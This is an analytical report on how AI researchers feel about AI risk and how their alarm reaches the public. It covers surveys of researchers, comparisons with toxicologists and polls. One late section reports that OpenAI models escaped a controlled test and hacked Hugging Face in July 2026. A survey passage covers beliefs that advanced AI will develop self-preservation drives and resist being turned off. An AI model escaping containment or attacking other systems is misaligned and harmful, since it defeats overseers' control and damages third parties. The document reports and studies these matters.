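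Bengio suspects that emotion distorted his judgement earlier, when he was calm. He argues that researchers want to see themselves as good people doing useful work, so they dismiss the thought that they are contributing to something destructive, or find arguments to reassure themselves. If he is right, pride in their work can blind researchers to risks they are best placed to see. However, he was explaining a view he had already rejected, and it is tempting to blame psychology for one's old mistakes. A colleague who was still unworried could reply that sounding the alarm also lets a scientist feel virtuous. Bengio concedes that biases probably still affect him, and asks people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

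Bengio also writes that he can't ignore his feelings for his 20-month-old grandchild. Love for a child is a reason to care more about a catastrophe, but it doesn't make one more likely. The essay gives a range of dates for the technology but no probability of catastrophe. Bengio cites the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard to explain why cautious people disagree about what to do. In 1939 Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought it conservative to play down the possibility. Szilard thought it conservative to assume that a chain reaction would happen and prepare for it.

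A BBC headline described Bengio as feeling "lost" over his life's work, and the news item *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks* repeated the claim. Bengio says he never said this and had instead called the situation emotionally challenging for people who had built their identity around doing something useful. But he was open about the strain, and TIME reported that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to begin to adjust.

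### Excitement, and what engineers miss

The same researchers have also felt excited about their work. Bengio remembers his early research as a "beautiful" pursuit of knowledge. Hinton told Fortune that researchers are driven less by thoughts of humanity's future than by curiosity about small problems, such as how to make a computer recognise things in images.

New models have excited researchers as well as frightened them. In early 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 before its release. Among other things, they asked it to write code that would draw a unicorn, though it had learned mainly from text. They called their paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which conveys how impressed they were. Bengio drew similar conclusions about the model's abilities, but his essay reads as an attempt to face the consequences, while the paper reads as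 the report of a discovery. Microsoft had also invested billions in OpenAI, which gave its researchers another reason to be pleased with the results.

For many engineers, the strongest feelings of 2025 and 2026 came from coding agents, which write, run and correct software from plain-English instructions. In February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, coined the playful term "vibe coding" for building software by telling an AI model what he wanted and barely looking at the code. That December, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In January 2026, he reported that within a few weeks he had gone from writing most of his code himself to leaving most of it to agents. He found programming more fun without the drudgery, but the change hurt his ego a little, and he noticed himself getting worse at writing code by hand.

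Anthropic found a similar mix among its own staff in August 2025, when it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. Many were pleased to finish more work and to take on tasks outside their speciality. Some missed writing code, or worried that their skills would decay and that they were asking colleagues for help less often. A few wondered whether they were automating themselves out of a job. The staff were talking to their employer about its main product, which may have made them more positive, but the company had little reason to invent their complaints.

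These engineers changed their minds about the value of their own skill. They described losing craft, companionship and job security, none of which implies anything in particular about the risk of catastrophe. An engineer can think AI is perfectly safe or support a pause, whether they grieve for hand-written code or enjoy working with an agent.

### The mood at NeurIPS 2025

More than 20,000 researchers went to San Diego in December 2025 for NeurIPS, the field's main academic conference. Hemmadi (2025), in *Nobody is talking about a bubble*, found them far more interested in how AI systems work and how to improve them than in whether AI shares were overpriced. Crowds filled the hall where researchers presented their papers on posters. Sara Hooker, co-founder of the AI company Adaption, said the excitement was "alive and well".

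Some speakers were less content. Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner, planned to argue that AI had to some extent "lost its way" as it became a huge industry, according to the NeurIPS (2025) conference programme. His complaint was scientific, since he wanted agents that keep learning.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci criticised researchers' fears. Princeton's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025) reports that she spoke to nearly 10,000 people. She argued that generative AI would cause major problems long before it posed any existential threat. It could make it impossible to tell what is real, what is human and what took someone hard work. She also expected companies to turn to advertising, which would reward them for keeping each user engaged and trusting. When an audience member objected that people already knew about these risks, she replied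 that she kept seeing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction".

She had a point about public debate, but some researchers were already discussing the harms she named. Two months earlier, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, had asked language-model researchers in a keynote at another conference whether the models were worth building. The written version, *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025), covers harms to people today and possible future ones.

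Landymore, in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*, portrayed the mood of the conference as much darker. The article retells a report by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic*, and its headline goes well beyond that report. Reisner criticised Bengio for dwelling on dangers that were years away while not mentioning fake videos already circulating. But he also wrote that many developers were thinking about AI's "most tangible problems" while imagined ones dominated public conversation.

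### How typical are the famous voices?

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey of ordinary AI researchers' worries, conducted from University College London. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from a list of 165,226 who had recently published AI papers. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The final analysis included 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited, and about three-quarters of them worked in universities or research organisations.

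Survey respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4%, or about 126 people, named existential risk. Another 1.4% said nothing worried them, and 1.0% worried that progress might slow down.

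Tufekci's worries were therefore closer to those of working researchers than her exchange with the audience suggests. Many respondents were also hopeful. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw a balance and 9% saw more risks. Three-quarters expected AI to improve access to education.

The 3.4% figure covers only existential risk, and it is easy to read too much into it. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "our survey suggests not", but also notes that a larger group worried about controlling future AI. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. With existential risk, these add up to 12%, or somewhat less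 if some answers had two of the labels. That is still a minority, but it is more than three times the 3.4% for existential risk alone.

The question also asked for only one worry. Suppose 100 researchers all think that AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity and is certain to spread misinformation. If they all write "misinformation", the survey will record nobody as worried about extinction. So the result shows which worry came to researchers' minds first, but not how many of them thought a catastrophe was likely.

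Safety researchers and their allies report very different views. In February 2026, organisers surveyed attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field that works on threats to humanity's survival. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

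| | O’Donovan and colleagues | Summit survey |
|---|---|---|
| Date | June–July 2024 | February 2026 |
| Respondents | 3,718 authors of AI papers | 59 leaders and thinkers on existential risk |
| Question | The one thing that worries you most about AI | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 |
| Result | 3.4% named existential risk | Median of 25% |

The first result is a share of people and the second is a probability, so they don't contradict each other, and subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

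A fixed probability question, which the AI Impacts surveys also put to conference authors, gets a number even from people who had never thought about the matter, and makes them think about extinction just before they answer. The summit's question did not mention AI, so the 25% covers every cause, and one respondent expected most of the danger to come from events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about "disempowerment". One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which that person thought might not even be bad.

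High estimates did not lead to uniform priorities either. On average, the summit group leaned slightly against giving more resources to addressing the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, while 73% wanted more for addressing the risk that people would use AI to seize power. Some may have thought work on misaligned AI already had a large enough share.

Self-selection affects both surveys, but the direction of the bias is easier to predict for the summit survey. People go to a meeting on existential risk because they already think the risk deserves their time, and the organisers warned that their sample probably leaned that way. In the UCL survey, the direction is unknown. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, or busy ones at the leading companies may have been less likely to. The survey was only in English, and it closed before the release of the first reasoning models, which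 work through a problem at length before answering. It is poor evidence of what researchers feel now, especially the company staff who issued warnings in September 2026.

### Worry in a survey is not a measured emotion

Neither survey measured emotion. Respondents to the UCL survey said what worried them but were not asked how strongly they felt. A researcher who typed "privacy" may have been very worried about it or may have given the first respectable answer that came to mind. Respondents at the summit gave probabilities, which people can do whether they are terrified or calm.

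To measure emotion, a study would have to ask the same researchers several times, using a standard questionnaire, how afraid, excited or guilty they felt, ideally before and after they used a new model. It would also have to ask them each time for a probability of harm, to see whether their feelings or their estimates changed first. Hardly any study has done this with people who build AI. Hinton told a journalist that he had slept poorly for months, which is among the few concrete symptoms on record.

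The personal accounts are also a selective sample, and they probably overrepresent strong reactions. Editors had good reason to print the story of a pioneer who had become afraid of his own invention. They were less likely to receive an essay from a researcher who tried GPT-4 in March 2023, thought it was quite good and carried on working as before.

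## Do experts judge AI risk by feeling, as the public does?

Hardly anyone has measured the emotions of people who build AI, so the best evidence on whether experts judge risk by feeling comes from surveys of toxicologists, who study how chemicals harm living things. Paul Slovic, known for his work on dread and the affect heuristic, began these surveys with colleagues in the late 1980s.

### Toxicologists

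In a survey of the British Toxicology Society, 91% of 312 respondents agreed that rationality suffers when emotions influence scientific judgements (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996, *Evaluating Chemical Risks*).

*Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (2004), by Slovic and three colleagues, summarises a later study in which members of the same society quickly rated 30 items, such as benzene, aspirin and dioxin in food, from bad to good. They then judged the risk of being exposed to each one at less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. At that dose, every risk should be close to zero, however people feel about the substance. But 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to give higher risk ratings to the items they felt worse about, with a median correlation of −0.50 between the two ratings.

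Fixing the dose removed most of the good reasons for the ratings to differ, so the toxicologists probably used their feelings as a guide. A few good reasons remain, though. For example, dioxin builds up in the body, and a toxicologist might trust the regulator's threshold for it less than the one for aspirin.

A toxicologist's general outlook seems to matter less when there are data to interpret. In the earlier survey, Slovic and colleagues averaged each person's risk ratings for 29 hazards, from tap water to nuclear waste. They also showed everyone the same table of results from tests of an unnamed chemical on rats and mice. Toxicologists who saw more risk in general were more likely to call the chemical a probable human carcinogen, but the correlation was only 0.14, accounting for about 2% of the variation in their answers. The toxicologists still disagreed widely, and only eight agreed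 with an official panel on all four animal studies. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, a Canadian survey, also linked toxicologists' technical judgements to their employer, gender and general view of society.

### Seventy-one possible futures

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge*, put similar questions to AI experts, surveying 119 academics who work on AI and about 1,100 members of the German public (the abstract gives 1,110 and the tables 1,100). *AI & Society* published the study as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), but the answers date from early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, according to Petrova (2026) in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*.

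Each person rated 15 statements about what AI would do within ten years, drawn at random from a list of 71. The statements ranged from "improves our health" to "can no longer be controlled by humans". People rated how likely each one was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be negative or positive overall. Brauner and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

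| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25.2 | +12.7 |
| Personal risk | +19.3 | +34.7 |
| Benefit | +15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts expected more from AI, saw less risk and more benefit in it, and still rated the 71 futures as slightly negative overall.

The experts gave a much lower risk rating than the public to AI that flies and lands planes (−13 against +37), but higher ones to AI that favours certain groups of people (+62 against +38), AI that writes news by itself (+70 against +50) and criminal misuse (+78 against +68). If liking AI had lowered all the experts' risk ratings, they should have rated these three risks lower than the public did as well.

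The risk ratings are hard to interpret, though. Experts rated the personal risk of AI destroying humanity at +31, far below the +74 they gave to AI knowing everything about them. They can't have meant that extinction would harm them less than a loss of privacy, but they thought extinction very unlikely (−76), and that probably lowered their risk rating.

The experts' answers are also weak evidence about engineers at the companies that build the strongest models. Brauner and colleagues wrote to about 450 researchers, many from their own academic networks, and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 119 respondents they kept, 77 lived in Germany, half had no more than five years' experience with AI, and 11 claimed only basic knowledge.

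### Risk and benefit in the two groups

Brauner and colleagues calculated the correlation between risk and benefit in two ways, and the results are easy to confuse.

| Correlation between risk and benefit | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Across people | −0.30 | −0.64 |
| Across scenarios | −0.53 | −0.52 |

A negative correlation across people, calculated from each person's average ratings, means that people who saw more risk in AI generally saw less benefit. A negative correlation across scenarios, calculated from the average ratings of each of the 71 statements, means that futures which looked riskier also looked less useful.

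Petrova took the negative correlations as a sign that both groups used the affect heuristic. The correlation across scenarios can't show that, because some scenarios really are both safer and more useful than others, as was true of the activities in the Swedish study. Because experts and the public rated the same scenarios, these real differences could also explain why the two groups had almost the same correlation despite differing so much in other ways.

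The correlation across people is more informative, but the random draw of statements probably contributed to it. Someone who was given several gloomy statements would have a high average for risk and a low one for benefit. Even so, the correlation was clearly weaker among the experts. They may rely less on one overall feeling, or they may just be better at answering questions about risk and benefit separately.

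Brauner and colleagues suggest that people may adjust their ratings of risk and benefit to keep them consistent. They describe the answers as affective because people were reacting to brief imaginary scenarios, but they didn't measure people's feelings or ask them to explain their ratings. Researchers could test for the affect heuristic by giving AI experts a paragraph about only the benefits of a system, as psychologists have done with nuclear power, and seeing whether the experts then give a lower probability for a specific accident.

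Experts and the public also differed in how their ratings of risk and benefit went with overall value. Brauner and colleagues fitted a formula to each group, which takes this form when the ratings run from −1 to +1:

- Experts: value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Benefit counted 3.19 times as much as risk in experts' judgements of overall value, and 1.95 times as much in the public's. If a person's risk rating rises by 20 points on the scale from −100 to +100 and their benefit rating stays the same, the overall value falls by about 4 points under the experts' formula and about 7 under the public's.

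Experts view AI more favourably than the public does because the two groups see different amounts of risk and benefit in it. How much weight each group gives to risk and benefit hardly affects the gap in overall value. Putting the experts' average risk and benefit ratings into the public's formula gives an overall value of about 0, slightly higher than the experts' actual average of −4. Putting the public's ratings into the experts' formula gives about −20, the same as the public's actual average.

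The difference in weights also depends on the method. When Brauner and colleagues compared scenarios instead of people, the two groups gave risk almost the same weight (−0.483 for experts and −0.504 for the public), and the main difference was that experts gave more weight to benefit.

### Excitement and concern in the United States

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) comes closer to measuring feelings, because Pew asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. The experts had written papers for or spoken at recent AI conferences. Pew surveyed both groups in the summer and autumn of 2024.

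| | Experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 38% | 38% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about loss of human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
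| Highly concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |

Experts were far more excited about AI than the public, but they were equally worried about bias and slightly more worried about inaccurate information. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, called the gap between the two groups "cavernous", which is fair for excitement but not for these two worries. As in the German study, experts who felt good about AI in general still worried about some of its specific failings.

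Gender can't explain much of the gap between experts and the public, even though most AI experts are men and men are more excited about AI than women are. Pew found that 30% of female experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 15% of men in the general public.

The gap on job losses may reflect disagreement about how much they matter, rather than whether they will happen. In the German study, experts thought it more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs (+57 against +46). They differed far more on whether this would be bad, with experts rating its overall value at +3 and the public at −34. Experts also thought it much more likely that AI would create many jobs (+16 against −31). If American experts think similarly, many of those who told Pew they weren't very worried still expect large job losses, which threaten an expert with skills in demand less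 than they threaten a translator.

### Do experts worry less because they know more?

In toxicology, some of the gap between experts and the public comes from knowledge. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, compared 170 American toxicologists with members of the public. The basic principle of toxicology is that a substance's harm depends on the dose, and many of the public didn't apply this to chemicals. Fewer than a quarter of a national sample recognised that exposure to a carcinogen doesn't make a person likely to get cancer later, compared with 91% of toxicologists in a British survey.

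Some knowledge of AI could reassure people in the same way. Automatic systems have landed airliners for decades, and knowing this gives people a reason to be less afraid of AI that flies planes. But AI has no settled principle, like the one about dose, that would show that most fears of catastrophe are mistaken. Research on the public is mixed. Brauner and colleagues cite two studies in which people who knew more about technology trusted AI more, and another in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risk.

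Whether experts judge AI risk by feeling may depend on what they know about. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about advanced AI.

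Field found two clusters of views. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a misbehaving system, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might be uncontrollable. They expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and thought AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People in the first cluster also tended to want advanced AI sooner.

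The clusters are tendencies, and many people held parts of both views. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, because a person can think a risk is exaggerated and still think it deserves attention.

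Respondents who knew the safety ideas were more worried. One was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Another was instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew it at least fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

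Field suggests that some experts dismiss catastrophic risk because they don't know the research on it, but his evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. And people can hold the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. In the survey, 51% agreed that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

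Field also tested whether reading about the risks would change experts' minds. He gave each respondent one of four short passages, chosen at random:

- a summary of fears about alignment by Stuart Russell, an author of a leading AI textbook
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mainly about other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
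- for comparison, a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction or human-level AI

Afterwards, respondents rated the nine statements again. Their concern rose slightly, but the changes were small enough to be due to chance. The emotional scenario had about the same effect as the news article. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", so vivid writing may put some experts off.

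This experiment can't show that experts are hard to frighten with a few paragraphs, though they may be. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage, which is enough to detect only large differences between passages. The experiment is also weak evidence about how much knowledge matters, because a five-minute excerpt gives a researcher much less new information than a month of reading would, and many of the researchers had probably met the main arguments before.

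### Do experts worry less because they like the work?

Experts' enthusiasm for AI could lower their estimates of its risk through the affect heuristic. Their careers and salaries could do the same by giving them a reason to want the risk to be low, as Bengio suspects happened to him before 2023. Self-selection could lower the average estimate without changing anyone's mind, because people who think AI is dangerous or dull may never enter the field. All three would make experts calmer than the public on average, so comparing the two groups can't show which are responsible.

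If money affects experts' judgements of risk, those judgements should differ by employer. Neil and colleagues found that toxicologists who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did, and called this "affiliation bias". The British survey shows how this bias might work. The table gives the share of each group that agreed with two statements about animal tests.

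| Statement | Industry | Government | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's | 51.7% | 50.0% | 36.9% |
| If a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will in humans | 29.7% | 35.2% | 39.3% |

Industry toxicologists had the most faith in animal tests in general, but the least when a test had found cancer. Government toxicologists, who had no products to defend, showed a similar drop, so what looks like a double standard favouring employers may have another explanation. One scientific reason to doubt such findings is that the animals receive enormous doses, and 86% of the whole sample agreed that animal studies overestimate the risk to humans for this reason.

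Gender also complicates the comparison. Women rated 27 of the 29 hazards as riskier than men did, and they made up 38% of the university toxicologists but only 23% of those in industry. Slovic and colleagues concluded that employer and opinion are linked, but they couldn't separate the causes.

AI experts differ in a similar way. Pew Research Center found that 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI, so company experts aren't simply more trusting in general. They may be loyal to their employers, know about safety work that outsiders don't see, or have chosen to work for companies because they already trusted them.

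Financial interest doesn't fully explain Field's results either. His industry respondents were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, averaging 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. But they were also the least likely to say that safety work often slows progress and wastes time (1.86, against 2.29 for academics and 2.14 for safety researchers). If they were defending their employers' interests, they should have been the most likely to say this. The groups are tiny, though. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people.

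### The certainty trough

People who work closely on a technology may also know more about its faults than its users do. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described this pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance systems. The engineers who built and tested the systems knew how uncertain the evidence for their accuracy was. People who were committed to the missile programme but didn't produce that evidence were much more confident. Critics of the programme and supporters of rival weapons had strong doubts. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work starts high, dips and then rises.

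By this account, a researcher who trains AI models should doubt them more than a manager who sells them, but working closely with a model doesn't always make people doubt it more. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen reported that some climate modellers in the United States were less alert to their models' flaws than scientists who worked less closely with the models. She thought this was partly because the modellers were invested in their models.

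The trough also describes uncertainty, which is different from fear. A researcher who doubts that her model can do what the company claims has reason to worry less about its power. If she doubts that the model's safety training works, she has reason to worry more. So even if the people closest to AI are the least certain about it, they could be either calmer or more alarmed than everyone else.

Pew's experts were more certain than the public, with only 9% unsure whether AI was more likely to benefit or harm them, compared with 33% of US adults. Many people who publish at AI conferences have never worked on the strongest models, so they may belong with the confident users in the trough. But a member of the public who answers "not sure" may never have thought about the question. A proper test would ask people at different distances from the same AI system for a range of probabilities and compare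 how wide the ranges are.

### Does alarm pay?

Sceptics similarly accuse experts who warn of catastrophe of gaining attention, status and funding by raising alarm. A professor who says AI could end humanity is more likely to appear on television than one who says it will probably be fine. Donors fund research on catastrophic risk, and a researcher who decided the risk was negligible might have to find other work.

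Both accusations deserve the same tests. The easiest is whether the expert has anything to gain, and most experts on both sides do. An engineer with company shares benefits if the public thinks AI is safe, and a safety researcher with a grant benefits if donors think it isn't. Finding such an interest therefore doesn't tell us whose estimate is wrong.

A more demanding test is whether opinions differ between groups with different interests, and they do. University experts trust companies less than company experts do, and safety researchers are far more worried than other experts. But self-selection could explain either difference. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came from a fellowship for people working on AI safety, and few people apply for one unless they are already worried. Self-selection is an equally good explanation for company engineers, who may have trusted companies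 before they joined one.

Double standards are better evidence of bias because they appear in a person's reasoning. A company engineer might demand proof that a dangerous behaviour will occur in real use but accept a good safety score from a laboratory test. A safety researcher might treat every laboratory failure as a sign of catastrophe but dismiss every success because the test was too easy. Researchers could look for both double standards by giving experts reports of the same test with opposite results and asking how reliable the method was. This would improve on the toxicology survey, whose two statements about animal tests differed in more than the result.

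Field's work shows why the standard has to apply to both sides. The fellowship that supplied most of his safety researchers also paid for the survey, and he concluded that some scepticism about AI risk may come from ignorance of safety research. A sceptic could call that conclusion convenient for AI safety. Field is entitled to reply, as an industry toxicologist with good data would be, that he published figures anyone can check and that the weak correlation would be just as weak if an AI company had paid for the survey.

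The most direct test would be to follow experts as they change jobs. If engineers become calmer after they join a company, or more alarmed after they receive a safety grant, the job probably affected their judgement, although they would also have learned new things there. If their opinions were already different before the move, those opinions led them to the job.

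## How does researchers' alarm reach the public?

Most people never speak to an AI researcher. They learn of researchers' fears from journalists, campaigners and politicians, who choose which parts to pass on and often add something of their own.

### The social amplification of risk

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes provoke huge public reactions. The accident at Three Mile Island, for instance, devastated the plant's owner, brought stricter regulation and strengthened opposition to nuclear power. Kasperson and colleagues took the word "amplification" from communications theory, where it covers both strengthening and weakening a signal. Their examples of weakening included radon in homes and driving without a seat belt, two well-documented dangers that drew little public interest.

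In this framework, information about a risk passes through "stations", which are people or organisations that receive a message, change it and send it on. The scientist who assesses the risk is one station, and so are the news media, campaign groups, public agencies and people's friends. A researcher's alarm about AI typically takes four steps:

1. An expert shows emotion, for example by resigning in public or telling an interviewer that she is afraid.
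2. Audiences read the emotion as information. People who can't inspect an AI model infer from her fear that something is wrong with it.
3. Journalists select the most striking sentence and others repeat it, so the same person may hear one warning from several places.
4. Companies, legislators and regulators respond, and their response becomes news in turn.

The message can change at every step. Kasperson and colleagues divided messages into facts, inferences, values and symbols, and thought that adding or removing symbols might be the most powerful way to amplify a message. Evan Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%", for example, came with a ten-year deadline and a remark that current models are not an extinction threat. Later in September, according to the Romanian news site Digi24, a campaigner in Brussels cited the estimate and said that nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance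 of exploding. This version added the image of an exploding plane and omitted the deadline and the remark about current models.

Jagiello and Hills (2018) found a similar drift in experiments. They gave people balanced information about a subject and had each person pass a message to the next in a chain. The message contained more negative statements the further it travelled, especially on subjects that people dread. Showing the original information again did little to correct this, though people who knew more about the subject were less affected.

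How far alarm spreads also depends on the hazard itself. *Social amplification of risk*, a related study of 128 hazard events, concluded that amplification strongly shaped the events' social and economic impact, but that the amount of amplification depended systematically on the characteristics of the hazard.

The framework is better at describing an outcry than at predicting one, and Kasperson and colleagues left open whether it would ever predict them. It is also hard to apply to AI because experts have not agreed on an estimate of the risk to compare with the public's reaction. Without one, an observer can show that more people are expressing alarm, or are using stronger language, but not that the alarm has grown out of proportion to the danger.

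### What people infer from a frightened expert

People start using each other's emotions as evidence in infancy. In a 1985 experiment, James Sorce and colleagues put one-year-olds on a glass-topped table with an apparent drop in the middle. When the mother on the far side looked happy, 14 of 19 babies crossed. When she looked afraid, none of 17 did. If the table had no apparent drop, few babies checked their mother's face. With AI, most adults are in a similar position to the babies who faced the drop, because they can't tell for themselves how dangerous the strongest models are.

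The psychologist Gerben van Kleef distinguishes two ways one person's emotion can influence another. An observer may draw a conclusion from it ("she is afraid, so she must have seen something bad") or may react emotionally, for example by becoming afraid too. To treat a researcher's fear as evidence of danger, people have to believe that she is sincere, that AI is what frightens her and that she knows something they don't.

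Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed adults in six countries for the news organisation Politico in September 2026. Digi24 reports that adults in all six tended to think that lab staff who warned of extinction were sincere, rather than marketing their products. In the US, Donald Trump's voters were more likely than Kamala Harris's to call the warnings marketing. Resigning probably makes a warning more convincing, because the researcher gives up a job. But a sincere expert can still be wrong, and Public First's question didn't cover whether people thought the warnings were accurate.

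The heads of AI companies have less credibility. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in them.

Strong emotion may also make an expert less persuasive. In 2019 the psychologists Lars König and Regina Jucks found that people trusted a speaker in a scientific debate less if he used aggressive language. People may react differently to fear, though, and sympathise with a frightened scientist.

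### From the July attack to the calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI models had escaped a controlled test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Straits Times, gives the fullest account of how researchers reacted. It draws on accounts from a dozen employees of AI companies. Nine of them said staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had gathered to discuss what to do. Many agreed that companies were building AI too quickly.

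These discussions were mostly private until 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". One Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat" public.

Hubinger posted his estimate the same day. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down. On 11 September, Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all". Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, released video testimonies, which let viewers judge a speaker's face and voice as well as the words. Roy Bahat, who runs an investment firm, said that sober researchers inside the labs were "now sounding terrified", though this is a second-hand report of their feelings.

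Executives and politicians followed within days. In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Members of Congress from both parties called for investigations. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, treated the warnings themselves as evidence, arguing that if the people developing the technology are clear about it, politicians should be too. Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to study whether the most advanced models need a compulsory off switch.

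Other powerful people undercut the researchers' warnings. President Trump called the warnings a hoax, and Digi24 reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser, also played down the danger.

Some of the executives had said similar things before, so the order of events alone doesn't show that one researcher's fear spread to everyone else. Altman wrote in 2023 that AI could cause "grievous harm", and Amodei called for regulation in 2025. They were also under pressure from their staff, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. We can't tell how much of what they said in September came from new alarm.

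### What the polls can show

Pollsters began to measure the public's reaction within a week. The table compares three polls. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll. *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (The Blaze, 2026) and the Ukrainian-language *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (Irtafax, 2026) both report Public First's poll for Politico. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the research centre AP-NORC.

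| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Result | Earlier result on the same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 US adults | 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, 11% a positive one | 36% negative in August |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | Over 2,000 people in each of six countries | 55% to 65%, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity | None reported |
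| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 US adults | 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the US, 8% too slowly | None reported |

The Politico and AP-NORC polls asked their questions only once, so they can't show that the warnings alarmed anyone. People might have given the same answers in the spring. In a poll that ended on 3 June, before both the attack and the warnings, 27% of 3,008 registered voters already thought human extinction from AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

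The 3-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll could be due to chance. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 percentage points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin of error for the change between them is about 4.2 points (3 × √2), which is larger than the rise.

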